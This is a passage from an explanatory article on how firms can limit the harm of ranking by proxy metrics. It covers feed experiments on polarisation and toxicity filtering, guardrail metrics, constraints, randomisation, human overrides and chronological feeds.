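| Gap in warmth towards own and other party, out of 100 | −1.5 points |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |

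The 1.5 points would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation, although the effect is small for any one person. Only the added news and the feed that promoted constructive posts while demoting outrage significantly reduced the hostility index on their own. The study was too small to show that these two were better than the other alternatives.

If outsiders can increase time spent on X while reducing hostility, as the rise in time spent suggests, then X had not already found the feed that keeps people there longest. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also reports drawbacks, and suggests that users' experiences got slightly worse partly because the team had not properly tested the new feeds on users beforehand. News about the other party may also be unpleasant to read.

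The researchers measured ten main outcomes and found significant changes in three. They could use data from only a little over half of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, although those who stopped using it or skipped the final survey did not differ significantly from the rest. In an earlier ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues found that the gap in warmth shrank by a similar amount, 2.1 points. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, because writers would then have a reason to be less hostile, but a browser extension cannot test this.

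### Is every added term another proxy?

Bridging scores and survey predictions are proxies too, so adding them could create new gaps between the score and the goal. For example, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a browser extension that hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a classifier predicted that more than a third of human raters would call them toxic. The researchers followed 664 people for six weeks, expecting that a less hostile feed might improve mental health.

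The filter made mental health worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness changed the most, and the harm was concentrated among users of Facebook and X, where more posts come from people they know. The researchers think the filter also removed news of what friends were arguing about.

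This is one fairly small study, and the larger field test, which moved hostile posts down instead of hiding them, found no effect on well-being. There are also good reasons besides the reader's mood to remove hateful posts, such as preventing violence. Still, a firm that used toxicity as a proxy for harm to readers would have made these readers worse off while its toxicity figures improved.

The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that adding terms is pointless. A second proxy helps if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose engagement and predicted survey answers each have a correlation of 0.5 with what users value. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has a correlation of 0.63. If their errors are the same, as they might be for likes and shares, the average still has a correlation of 0.5.

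Manheim adds that people quickly optimise whatever is easy to measure, so even a rough measure of a neglected outcome can help a lot. A school that measures time spent in art classes has at least some reason not to abolish them. But adding measures makes the score more complex, and with thirty terms it becomes hard to see what the score rewards or how somebody could exploit it. A firm also needs to keep at least one measure of the valued outcome, such as a survey, out of the score so that it has an independent check on the ranking.

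### Constraints and guardrails

A weight lets the system trade one outcome for another, whereas a constraint sets a limit that applies regardless of revenue. To sell fewer products that customers return, a shop could use a weight that subtracts 5 cents from a product's expected revenue for each percentage point of its predicted return rate. It could instead use a constraint that excludes any product with a predicted return rate above 10%, then rank the rest by expected revenue.

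| Product | Expected revenue | Predicted returns | Score with the weight | Allowed by the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $3.00 | 30% | $1.50 | No |
| Q | $2.00 | 9% | $1.55 | Yes |
| R | $1.80 | 2% | $1.70 | Yes |

The weight ranks the products R, Q, P, while the constraint ranks Q above R and excludes P. If P's expected revenue rose to $4.00, its weighted score would be $2.50 and it would rank first, but the constraint would still exclude it. However, the constraint treats return rates of 9% and 2% as equally good, and it would exclude an excellent product with a return rate of 10.1%.

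Walmart applied a similar principle in training by counting engagement only for products already rated relevant, so that popularity could not make up for a poor match. In Desai and colleagues' offline tests, 87.3% of the top 25 products were relevant after training on relevance alone, and 87.7% were relevant when engagement was added. Adding engagement also raised the share of products in the more popular half by 14.3 percentage points.

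Firms can apply the same idea when they decide which changes to launch. A *guardrail metric* is a measurement that must not fall below a set level, whatever happens to the main objective. For example, a subscription service might reject a change that raises revenue if it also lowers renewals.

The usual mistake is to treat "no significant fall" as "no fall". Suppose ten changes each lower the renewal rate by 0.1 percentage points, and each test has a standard error of 0.1 points. Each test would detect the fall only about 17% of the time, so on average about eight of the ten changes would pass, and together they would lower the renewal rate by about 0.8 points. Under a stricter rule, the firm would launch a change only if the confidence interval excludes any fall larger than it can accept. This would require bigger tests, and the firm should still check the combined effect of its launches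 against a holdout.

Limits can also become targets. Manheim repeats an observation that once regulators set maximum working hours for airline crews, airlines tried to schedule everyone as close to the maximum as possible. Similarly, sellers who know that a shop excludes products with return rates above 10% have little reason to get below 9%.

### Searching less hard

If a proxy is reasonable for most items but badly wrong for a few, a firm can keep the proxy and rely on it less. One way is to stay close to a ranking that the firm already trusts, an approach that the computer scientist Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues have developed for proxies that correlate with the goal under an existing policy. Suppose a shop has five products and now shows each of them equally often:

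| Product | Proxy score | True value | Share now | Share after a small shift | Share if the top score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| C | 3 | 5 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| D | 4 | 6 | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| E | 5 | 2 | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| Average value | | | 3.40 | 3.65 | 2.00 |

Always showing the top-scoring product makes customers worse off than ignoring the score. The small shift makes them better off, even though it also favours E. In general, changing each product's share in proportion to how far its score is above or below average raises average value whenever score and value are positively correlated among the products the shop shows now. The shop can estimate that correlation from a sample of its current customers, without knowing anything about extreme scores.

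The guarantee assumes that the products don't change, so it fails if sellers respond by gaming the score. It also weakens if each new ranking becomes the baseline for the next, because many small shifts can add up to a large one. Where the proxy's errors are harmless, a shop that stays close to its current ranking gives up gains. If a hospital already overlooks the sickest patients because of its current ranking, it would have little reason to stay close to that ranking.

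The other way is to choose at random among the high-scoring options. In the earlier example of the shop with ten mispriced products, the average value was 0 for the top ten and about 1.46 for the top 100. A shop that put a random member of the top 100 first would therefore do much better than one that always chose the highest score. Random choice also limits the damage from rare disasters. If the shop picks at random from the top 1%, each of those products is at most 100 times as likely to appear first as it would be in a random pick from the whole catalogue. So if a random pick from the whole catalogue would do 1 cent of harm on average, one from the top 1% would do at most $1 on average.

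Manheim also recommends using randomness to discourage gaming. If sellers don't know how much each part of a score will count, they gain less from exploiting one part. But random weights reflect the goal less accurately, and sellers may reasonably feel that the shop is treating them unfairly.

### Decisions left to people

Platforms let users correct their feeds with buttons such as "see less like this". Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of users use these controls, apart from following accounts. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on their posts when they had to change the setting themselves, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default. Because defaults have such a large effect, low use of a control is poor evidence that people don't want what it does.

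The few users who give feedback provide useful information. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike, and included the prediction in its ranking. Users' ratings of posts as worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the amount of inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. Groups can abuse such buttons by coordinating to report their opponents, so some platforms limit how much any one person's reports count.

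From autumn 2026, YouTube plans to let American users create several personal feeds, such as one for long documentaries and one for half-hour podcasts, according to 24tv.ua's *YouTube запускає персональні стрічки, даючи нам контроль над тим, що ми бачимо* (2026) ("YouTube launches personal feeds, giving us control over what we see"). This would let people state a purpose that their past clicks might not reveal, although software would still choose the videos in each feed.

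A firm can also let its staff overrule the score. This should help when they know something the score leaves out, and hurt when they only add noise or prejudice. In the OpenAI case described earlier, some testers sensed before a model's release that its behaviour was off, and the company would have done better to listen to them. In the bail simulations, however, following the model could have reduced both crime and racial disparities compared with the judges' own decisions.

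The doctors at the hospital that ranked patients by cost corrected little of the ranking's bias. They may have had little chance to, because the hospital asked them to consider only patients above the 55th percentile of the score. Reviewers who see only the people the software selected can remove bad choices but can't add anyone it wrongly left out, so they also need to see some of the cases it rejected.

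A firm can test whether its salespeople choose leads better than its software does. Each time a salesperson wants to replace a lead that the software chose, the firm records both leads and flips a coin to decide which one the salesperson calls. If the salespeople choose better, their leads will have better results on average. To distinguish a closing rate of 20% from one of 10%, the firm would need about 200 calls to each group of leads. It should measure later costs as well as sales, or it will penalise staff who avoid customers likely to ask for a refund.

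Human judgement also relies on proxies. Manheim notes that when colleagues rate each other's work, some people put effort into being liked, and the rating takes time that everyone could have spent working.

### Ranking by time, or not at all

The most drastic remedy is to stop predicting what people want. Social networks can do this by showing the newest posts first. Earlier experiments found that users of these chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms and sometimes saw more untrustworthy or abusive posts. Stray and colleagues cite the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram and a 2026 study of X by Gauthier and colleagues, none of which found that chronological feeds changed hostility between parties.

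Sorting by time is also a ranking, and it rewards frequent posting. An account that posts 30 times a day gets 30 times as much space as one that posts once, whether or not anyone wants to read its posts. Even the "chronological" feeds in platforms' experiments usually keep some quality filters and rules about variety.

Manheim argues that abandoning a metric can still be right, because leaving something unmanaged is better than managing it in a way that makes it worse. He thinks abandoning it is most likely to be right where people already care about doing the job well, and cites research in which giving civil servants more autonomy worked better than monitoring them closely.

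Doing without a score is easiest when the list is short. A sales team that gets twelve leads a week can read the notes on each one and call them all. A marketplace with a million products has to put them in some order, and alphabetical order wouldn't help shoppers.
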